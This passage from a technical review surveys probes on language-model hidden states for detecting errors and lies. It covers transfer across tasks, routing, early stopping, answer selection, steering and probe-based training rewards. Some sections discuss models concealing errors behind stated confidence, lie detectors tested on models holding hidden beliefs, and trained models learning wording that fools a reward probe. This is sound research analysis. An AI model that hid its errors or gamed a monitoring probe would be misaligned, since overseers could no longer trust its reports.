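In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven question sets, mainly for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. They call this near-orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term, since a similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. This model's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions there usually have a similarity within 0.04 of zero, so a similarity of 0.3 or 0.4 would suggest that two probes share something.

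The pattern of transfer was similar to that in Orgad and colleagues' results. Probes worked across three sets of general factual questions, two of which had a similarity above 0.7, but probes for biology and mathematics transferred poorly. Over all pairs, similarity and transfer correlated only moderately, at 0.59.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, get a much closer relationship by taking into account how much the hidden states vary in each direction:

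cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. Suppose a hidden state consists of two uncorrelated numbers, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. Two probes with weights (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.6, so they seem to disagree. With the formula above, their similarity is 96/104 ≈ 0.92, because most of the variation in both probes' scores comes from the first number.

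This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The result is less surprising given that the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the probes trained on each test task had AUROCs above 0.95. A probe whose scores agree with those of a nearly perfect probe must also rank the examples well. The measure also requires a probe trained on the new task, so it can't predict transfer to a task without labels.

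### Detecting the benchmark instead of the error

Some probes may fail to transfer because they never learned much about errors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines RAGTruth, a dataset that combines question answering, summarising and describing structured data. In Llama 2 7B's responses, 86% of the data descriptions contained unsupported content, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

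The researchers then wrote a rule that labels every data description as bad and everything else as good. Its AUROC was 0.71, about the same as a semantic entropy probe (0.71) and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier (0.70). ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector that uses attention, scored 0.73 to 0.75. A logistic regression on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.80 over the whole benchmark, but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task.

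When Dubanowska and colleagues trained these kinds of detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, all the AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. Much of the detectors' performance on RAGTruth had come from recognising the task, which doesn't help on a dataset with only one task. RAGTruth's mix of tasks may also have helped the probes of Rathmayr and colleagues, which did well on it.

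Artificial statements cause a related problem. If a false statement gives hydrogen the atomic number 34, a probe may detect only that the sentence is odd. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built more plausible false statements from tables, and made further datasets from text the tested models had generated. On two open-weight models, their results partly confirmed earlier findings, but generalising to the model-generated text remained difficult. Azaria and Mitchell had seen the same difficulty, to a lesser degree, with sentences OPT wrote.

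### Training on many tasks

A probe trained on one dataset can rely on cues that work only there. Training on many datasets should favour cues that work in all of them. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone. It was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others, where chance is 50% and asking the model directly gave 63%.

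Training probes on more than 40 datasets raised their accuracy to about 70% on kinds of tasks that were absent from training. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and ten examples per dataset were enough for good results. The probes used the outputs of selected attention heads, which worked better than full hidden states.

However, most of the wrong answers Liu and colleagues used were wrong options from multiple-choice questions or convincing false answers written by GPT models, not the probed model's own mistakes. If those false answers share a style, a probe could transfer to a new dataset by recognising that style.

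Azizian and colleagues used the tested model's own answers and got a more negative result. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that seventh task. Replacing the linear probe with a mixture of 16 small networks didn't help. But six tasks offer much less variety than 40 datasets, and matching a probe trained on the target task is a harder standard than beating chance.

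### Is there one general direction?

Ying and colleagues argue that both general and task-specific directions exist. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five types of statements, whose truth depended on definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction or ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others.

The same probes scored about 0.55, close to chance, on two tests of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest. But a probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction already existed and that training on a single type had failed to find it.

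A small example shows why this doesn't settle the matter. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state carry information about correctness:

| Task | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trivia | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Arithmetic | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

A probe trained on trivia has the weights (1, 0), so it gives every arithmetic answer a score of 0 and has an AUROC of 0.5 on arithmetic. A probe trained on both tasks can use the weights (1, 1), which give every correct answer a score of 1 and every wrong one −1. It works perfectly on both tasks, even though neither number represents correctness in general. If a third number represented correctness on a third task, this probe would fail on that task.

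A probe trained jointly on several tasks can therefore succeed by adding up separate signals. Azizian and colleagues found this behaviour. Their probe trained on all seven tasks worked about as well as one made by summing the weights of seven separate probes, and both were only slightly worse than using a different probe for each task. The two papers report similar results for joint training but draw opposite conclusions.

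Interventions also suggest that the general direction may be a sum of task-specific directions. Ying and colleagues added directions to the activations of a smaller Llama model and measured how strongly it favoured correct answers over wrong ones. Most task-specific directions slightly increased this preference, while the general direction slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the model may use only the task-specific directions.

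Transfer among the five types of statement is better evidence of something shared, because it doesn't depend on joint training. There is also good evidence of task-specific information. After the researchers removed the directions that several types shared, they still found directions that worked for one type and were near chance on the rest.

The tests of lying are weak evidence about correctness because they use different labels. When the prompt asks for dishonesty, a true statement counts as a lie, so a probe that followed factual truth would rank the examples backwards. Role-play raises a similar problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight published probes it tested failed, especially when the right and wrong answers came from the same character.

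### Different directions, or no signal at all?

A failed transfer can also mean that the new task has no readable signal. Poulis and colleagues could check for this because they also trained a probe on each new task. A probe trained on statements that count two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements that count five, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the signal was there but in another direction. For equations with three operations, even a probe trained on them reached only 0.59 with one of the prompts, so there was little signal to transfer. The model would normally write out its working for a calculation like this, but here it had to judge each equation without doing so.

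Poulis and colleagues found that probes sometimes transferred very well between different skills. A probe trained on equations with a single operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities. Azizian and colleagues, by contrast, found a separation between mathematics and factual questions, but their probes judged the model's own answers to varied questions, while Poulis and colleagues used short statements with fixed wording. A model may represent the truth of such statements more uniformly than the correctness of its own answers.

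When the prompt also included a question about whether the statement was correct, the average AUROC rose from 0.96 to 1.00. But probes trained with and without this question had directions with low cosine similarity in most layers, so changing the prompt can make a probe fail even if the task stays the same.

### Making answer cues uninformative

Bhandari and colleagues kept a single training dataset, TriviaQA, and changed the labels. With ordinary labels, a probe can exploit anything that tends to accompany correct answers, such as their length. Bhandari and colleagues therefore added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and read the hidden state there. The probe had to predict whether the added word was appropriate:

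| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---:|
| Correct | True | 1 |
| Correct | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

The training data contained equal numbers of the four classes, so neither the length of an answer nor the added word predicts the label on its own. Even if short answers are usually right, a short answer is just as likely to come with "True" as with "False", so its label is 1 half the time.

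The table compares the AUROCs of these four-class probes with those of ordinary probes that read the end of the answer. Both kinds were small neural networks trained only on TriviaQA. HaluEval is a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, but only its questions were used here.

| Model | TriviaQA, four-class | TriviaQA, ordinary | HaluEval, four-class | HaluEval, ordinary | PopQA, four-class | PopQA, ordinary |
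|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The four-class probes did better than the ordinary probes in five of the six tests on new datasets, and the average gain over all six was 0.05. For Gemma and Llama, the four-class probes did worse on TriviaQA itself, as we would expect if the ordinary probes had relied on cues specific to that dataset. This explanation doesn't fit Qwen, whose ordinary probe was weak on TriviaQA too.

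Balanced classes don't remove every shortcut. A probe could predict 1 for a short answer followed by "True" or a long answer followed by "False", and 0 otherwise. If 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong, this rule is correct 70% of the time. A linear probe can't compute it from separate features for answer length and the appended word, but a neural network can. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their network may do something similar.

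Besides being trained on different labels, the two kinds of probe read different tokens, and their test sets weren't identical. The added word may itself lead the model to represent whether the answer is right, much as the instruction did in the tests by Poulis and colleagues. Training an ordinary probe at the added word would show how much the labels contribute.

A probe that works well on one new dataset may work poorly on another. With Gemma's hidden states compressed to 64 directions, a probe kept 95% of its above-chance AUROC on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 directions, it kept 75% on HaluEval and nothing significant on PopQA. All three datasets also consist of short factual questions, and other studies had already found some transfer between tasks of this kind.

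### Choosing a threshold for a new task

A probe may rank answers well on a new task and still accept too many wrong ones, because its scores are higher or lower overall than in training. To limit this, Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and aimed to accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on the seventh.

With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% of the wrong answers on average, but at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A stricter method set the threshold using other tasks and allowed for differences between them. It reduced the average share of wrong answers accepted to 9%, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

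If a probe still ranks answers well on a new task, a few labels from that task can help calibrate its scores. In the study of medical statements described earlier, Platt scaling removed more than half of the calibration error. It couldn't have fixed a probe whose direction was wrong for the new task.

### Transfer in long outputs and reasoning models

Very little of this evidence concerns long outputs or reasoning models. Most of the studies used single statements or short answers. RAGTruth contains longer texts, but the detectors gave each one a single score. Poulis and colleagues say they didn't test reasoning models. For factual prose, the main result is that probes trained on long texts work better on short answers than probes trained on short answers work on long texts.

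Existing results for reasoning models also suggest that transfer depends on the skill involved. Zhang and colleagues' probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, trained on GSM8K, transferred well to MATH but poorly to logic questions. Gnosis worked on MMLU-Pro without training on it, but its training data included both trivia and mathematics, which cover much of what MMLU-Pro tests.

In a larger test, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) evaluated lie detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict their statements. Every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the chain of thought still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the chain of thought to verify the beliefs. These detectors look for a conflict between a model's statements and what it represents as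 true, which may not exist when the model makes a mistake.

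## Does acting on a probe's score make answers better or cheaper?

Some uses of a probe's score are much more demanding than others. A system can decline hard questions using only a rough measure of difficulty, but to choose between two answers to the same question, it needs a score that differs between them. Changing the hidden states can improve an answer only if the model uses the information that the probe reads.

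### Declining and routing

In the earlier example, the model's success rate is 90% on half the questions and 10% on the rest. If it answers 100 such questions, it gets 50 right. If it declines the hard half, it gets 45 of the other 50 right, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, but it gives five fewer correct answers.

A system can also pass hard questions to a stronger model, which is called routing. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with their pre-generation probes. They had five options: two models with 7 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For each question x, the router picks the option i with the highest value of:

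pᵢ(x) − λ × cᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probe's estimate that option i will succeed, cᵢ is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.2, a cheap option costs 0.1 and an expensive one costs 1. If the probe's estimates are 0.80 for the cheap option and 0.90 for the expensive one, their values are 0.78 and 0.70, so the router picks the cheap option. If the estimates are 0.30 and 0.70, the values are 0.28 and 0.50, and the router picks the expensive one.

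The table shows results on the 5,000 test problems of MATH. Every option answers by majority vote over five attempts.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
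| Router with perfect predictions | 95.7% | $6.37 |

The router matched the accuracy of high effort at 69% lower cost, which the paper rounds to 70%. But most of that saving is available without a probe, because medium effort costs 71% less than high effort and is only 0.6 points less accurate. Compared with medium effort, the router with λ = 0.2 was 12% cheaper and 0.3 points more accurate.

Results on the other tests were similar. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the router matched high effort's 93.3% for $1.13 instead of $1.74. But reaching 83.3% cost $0.54 with the router and $0.49 with medium effort. On GSM8K, always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave 94.5% for $0.43, while the router needed $0.47. The researchers also varied λ on the test problems, whereas a user has to choose it in advance.

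Better predictions could save much more, although no probe could match the results in the last row of the table, since some outcomes depend on chance. It is unclear how much of the benefit depends on hidden states. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH, a classifier that used only the question's words predicted success with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for the probe. However, Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't build a router from that classifier.

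### Stopping a chain of thought early

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer that is already right. Zhang and colleagues used their probe to score each intermediate answer in turn and cut the trace at the first one above a threshold. In the earlier counting example, suppose the answers 53, 47 and 47 score 0.30, 0.88 and 0.96. With a threshold of 0.85, the model stops at the first 47 and skips the final check, but with a threshold of 0.9 it still runs that check.

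R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 88.6% of MATH problems right without stopping early. Stopping early with a threshold of 0.9 on the probe's score gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.85 used 24% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy to 88.2%, a difference of about two problems. Stopping every trace after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens.

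These savings come from cutting finished traces in which Gemini had already located the answers. A live system would have to locate them while the model writes. The study also doesn't compare this method with stopping when the model repeats an answer, which requires no hidden states.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) raise two more concerns in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. The early-stopping test allowed at most 10,000 tokens per problem, but when they ran a similar model on AIME 2025, 56.7% of its traces were longer than that. MATH was also public before the models were trained, so the probe may partly detect memorised answers.

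Early stopping can work without a probe that detects correctness. If a model has already reached a wrong answer and would give the same one at the end, stopping there saves tokens without lowering accuracy. A correctness probe would let the model continue, using more tokens to reach the same wrong answer.

Two newer methods use probes to detect when a model has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe predicts which option of a multiple-choice question DeepSeek-R1 will choose. Once one option's probability passes a threshold, the reasoning can stop and the probe's choice serves as the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), cutting traces where probes detected that a reasoning model had committed to its answer gave better results than cutting every trace at a fixed percentage of its length. The gap was largest on AIME 2025.

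### Choosing among several answers

A probe that chooses among several answers to the same question has to compete with majority voting, which needs no training.

Suppose a model attempts a question five times. Three attempts give the answer 40, with probe scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. One gives 36, with a score of 0.9, and one gives 38, with a score of 0.3. A majority vote picks 40. Best-of-n, which takes the answer with the single highest score, picks 36. A weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each answer, picks 40, with a total of 1.9 against 0.9 for 36. If the three 40s had scored only 0.2 each, the weighted vote would have picked 36.

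*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) compared these rules using a probe called LiLaVe. The probe takes the hidden states of a response's last 16 tokens at five layers, scores each of the 80 states with a set of decision trees, and averages the scores. For Llama-3.1-8B on five sets of mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.78 to 0.93. A language model trained to judge solutions from the text reached 0.75 to 0.90, so LiLaVe's main advantage is that it needs fewer resources. It was trained on about 5,000 examples per set, compared with more than 250,000 for the text judge.

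With up to 16 answers per question, the weighted vote did best on all four problem sets. Its lead over a plain vote was largest on MATH. On two sets of school-level word problems, the lead was small and shrank as the number of answers grew. Best-of-n did worse than the weighted vote and, with many answers, worse than the plain vote too.

Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that best-of-n can go wrong because some wrong answers happen to score very high. If each wrong answer independently has a 2% chance of scoring that high, the chance that at least one does is 6% among three wrong answers and 28% among 16.

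In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues also found best-of-n disappointing. The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems with 12 answers per problem.

| Way of choosing | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random answer | 56% | 72% |
| Best probe score | 62% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect choice | 88% | 91% |

The probe for the 3B model had an AUROC of 0.95 across problems, but choosing answers by its score was only slightly better than chance. Yuan and colleagues didn't test a weighted vote, so their result doesn't contradict the gains from LiLaVe.

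Two other 2026 studies found no clear benefit from choosing the answer with the highest probe score. Zhuang and colleagues found that this trailed a weighted vote by more than 10 points on average with the same compute. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the reasoning model Qwen3-14B wrote 32 traces for each factual question. Choosing the trace with the highest score gave 77.8% accuracy on TriviaQA and 45.8% on NQ-open, while a majority vote gave 77.1% and 49.2%. Picking a correct trace whenever there was one would have given 87.9% and 69.5%, so both methods often missed a correct answer that was among the 32.

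Voting is hard to beat because it almost never fails when most of the answers are right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared voting with a verifier that doesn't use hidden states, on 472 GSM8K problems for which a model gave both right and wrong answers in 32 attempts. On the 331 problems where most answers were right, voting was right 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%. On the rest, voting was right 19.3% of the time, and the reported totals imply about 38% for the verifier. Overall, the verifier was slightly ahead, at 76.5% to about 75.4% for voting. Orgad and colleagues' probes had shown the same pattern on trivia.

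Voting can also take less compute if a probe's score determines when to vote. Piotrowski and colleagues generated one answer, accepted it if its score was high, and otherwise sampled more answers for a vote. When the total number of answers was limited, this was more accurate than always voting on the two sets for which they show results. Part of the gain may come from generating the first answer without randomness, which usually gives better single answers.

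### Asking the model to try again

Another option is to show the model its answer and ask it to correct any mistakes. The risk is that it also changes answers that were right. The change in accuracy among the retried answers is:

w × f − (1 − w) × b

Here w is the share of retried answers that were wrong, f is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and b is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Suppose the model corrects 20% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong. If 20% of all answers are wrong, retrying every answer lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points. If a probe selects a group of answers of which 60% are wrong, retrying only that group raises accuracy within it by 8 points.

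Piotrowski and colleagues found that asking Llama-3.1-8B to correct every answer lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 points. Asking it to correct only answers with low probe scores gave clear gains on two sets of problems and small gains on the other two. The best threshold was different for each set, so a user would need labelled examples to find it.

Retrying answers didn't help in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, mainly because the models fixed only about 3% of their mistakes. Retrying every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points for both Qwen models. Retrying only the wrong answers, identified with an answer key, raised it by just 1 point, and a perfect probe would have selected the same answers.

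In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) tried to make correction easier. When a probe predicted that a solution was likely to fail, the model wrote a question about its own reasoning. A second copy of the model answered it, and the first copy then rewrote the doubtful step. In the most selective version, which also used a process reward model to decide when to check, 51.4% of the 539 solutions that triggered a question were wrong.

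Finding errors worked much better than fixing them. Accuracy on the 539 solutions rose by only 0.22 points. It rose by 19.3 points on the 28 problems that the model had got wrong in all five earlier attempts, but fell by 13.8 points on the 135 that it had got right every time.

### Does the model hide its errors?

Yuan and colleagues argue that models detect their own mistakes internally but express confidence in them. For each of nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, they trained a linear probe on the last token of 100 solutions to MATH problems.

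The AUROC of 0.95 is for Qwen2.5-3B. The other four models with reported results had AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.85 on 200 separate problems. Qwen2.5-3B's average self-rated confidence was 4.55 out of five for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. In 65% of the wrong solutions, its self-rated confidence was at least 4 while the probe's estimated chance of an error was above one half.

A probe on only the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given the text of that step. Much of the gap of 0.20 could come from the probe detecting which problems are hard, because the hidden state also contains information about the question, which the text classifier didn't see. Yuan and colleagues instead treat the gap as information that the model conceals. The 0.79 shouldn't be compared with the 0.95, because it comes from a test with 89 solutions, in which a probe on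 the complete solution reached only 0.80.

To control for difficulty, the researchers sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both kinds. Wrong solutions tended to get higher error scores for three of the instruction-tuned models. The difference was much smaller for Qwen2.5-14B. For the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrong solutions scored slightly lower on average over 14 problems, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.447). Its AUROC of 0.85 across problems may therefore reflect difficulty alone.

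### Changing the hidden states

Steering means changing a model's hidden states while it writes. Yuan and colleagues removed a probe's direction from the hidden state as described earlier, but multiplied the part they subtracted by a strength α. Setting α to 1 removes the error signal completely, and larger values reverse it. If the model used this signal, removing or reversing it might improve its reasoning. Accuracy rose by at most 3 points for the 3B model and 4 points for the 7B model, and the strongest setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6 points.

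They also tried patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another. They took the hidden states from a correct solution and mixed them into a new attempt at the same problem:

| Change | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Replace with states from a correct solution | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Mix in 50% of the correct solution's states | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

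Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal indicates correctness but doesn't cause it. The patching results are weak evidence for this. A hidden state also represents the current word and its place in the text, so an equal mixture of two states may be unlike anything the model normally produces. That probably explains the total failure at 50%. The accuracies are also consistent with tests of only 23 and 15 problems, in which case the 7B model's rise from 0.33 to 0.47 is two more correct answers.

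ChainSearch, an artificial search task by Nwadike and colleagues, allows a more thorough test. A model with 3 million parameters, trained from scratch, has to reach a target using six given numbers. If the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425, the model might first compute 6 × 75 = 450 and fail to reach 425 from there. It could then go back, compute 10 × 50 = 500 and subtract 75. A program can check at every step whether the target is still reachable, so the labels are exact.

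Probes on this model predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC reaching about 0.94 by the end of a trace. The researchers then steered the model with three kinds of direction: the probe's weights, the average difference between correct and incorrect traces, and a vector trained to make correct final answers more likely.

None of the steering methods helped consistently. In tests on 256 problems, the trained vector at its best improved five answers and made three worse, while the average difference at its best improved five and made four worse. Steering all 22 attention heads with the probe's weights improved three answers and made seven worse. Steering at several points in a trace mostly did harm. This is a tiny model on one task, so larger models might respond differently. But because even a vector trained for the purpose failed, a badly chosen direction is a less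 likely explanation for these results.

### Why a readable signal may not be one the model uses

A probe's weights may point in the wrong direction for steering, even when the probe is accurate. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, plus some noise, and a second number is just that noise. A probe with the weights (1, −1) cancels the noise and separates the answers perfectly. But steering along (1, −1) changes both numbers, although only the first depends on whether the answer is correct.

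The signal may also be a by-product of the computation. For example, if a probe detects that a problem is hard, erasing that information doesn't make the problem easier. Or each question may need a different change, so no single direction works for all of them.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found evidence for this last explanation. They gave two instruction-tuned models 25 kinds of question, with and without a chain of thought. They copied single hidden states from the chain into the direct-answer prompt and checked which copies made the model answer correctly. They then computed a direction for each question by subtracting half the average of the unsuccessful states from the average of the successful ones.

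Turning one hidden state towards that direction raised the accuracy of direct answers from 46% to 85% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 52% to 86% for Qwen2.5-7B. Both results are higher than the models' accuracy with a full chain of thought (69% and 77%). But steering with the average of the directions within each task gave accuracies of 46% and 50%, no better than without steering.

The method needs the correct answer to sort the hidden states, so it doesn't work on questions whose answers are unknown. The direction may also partly contain the answer itself. If the correct answer to a yes-no question is "Yes", any state that pushes the model towards "Yes" counts as successful. The experiment still shows that changing a hidden state can change an answer from wrong to right, so steering probably doesn't fail simply because hidden states have no effect on answers.

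### Probe scores as a training reward

Researchers can use a probe's score to train a model instead of steering it as it writes. The model writes answers, the probe scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct claims in its text that probes flagged as false. Other probes scored these retractions and corrections. Training and choosing the best of 32 samples together reduced hallucinations by 58%.

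A model trained on a probe's score may learn to produce answers that score well without becoming more accurate. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including errors that the probe misses, much as best-of-n selects wrong answers with unusually high scores. A model might also make fewer false claims by saying very little. Because the probes aren't designed to detect other qualities, Prasad and colleagues multiplied the probe's reward by a language model's rating of those qualities.

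The reward probes read the hidden states of the original model, not those of the model being trained. The trained model can still learn wording that misleads the probe, but it can't raise its reward by changing how it represents errors internally. Once a model has been trained on a probe's score, that score is no longer an independent test of the model's accuracy, so researchers need another check, such as looking up the claims.

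Training on a probe's score can also reward the wrong behaviour if the probe measures something other than correctness. *PAIR* (2026) studied agents that work through tasks in several steps. When the earlier text contained an error, probes on hidden states tracked whether the next step agreed with the agent's earlier conclusions rather than whether it was correct. If an agent first noted a wrong date and later found the right one, a reward based on such a probe could penalise the correction. PAIR therefore adjusts the probe's score with a second classifier that reads attention patterns, and reports that this restores much of the lost performance. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also bases its training reward on attention, in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents.
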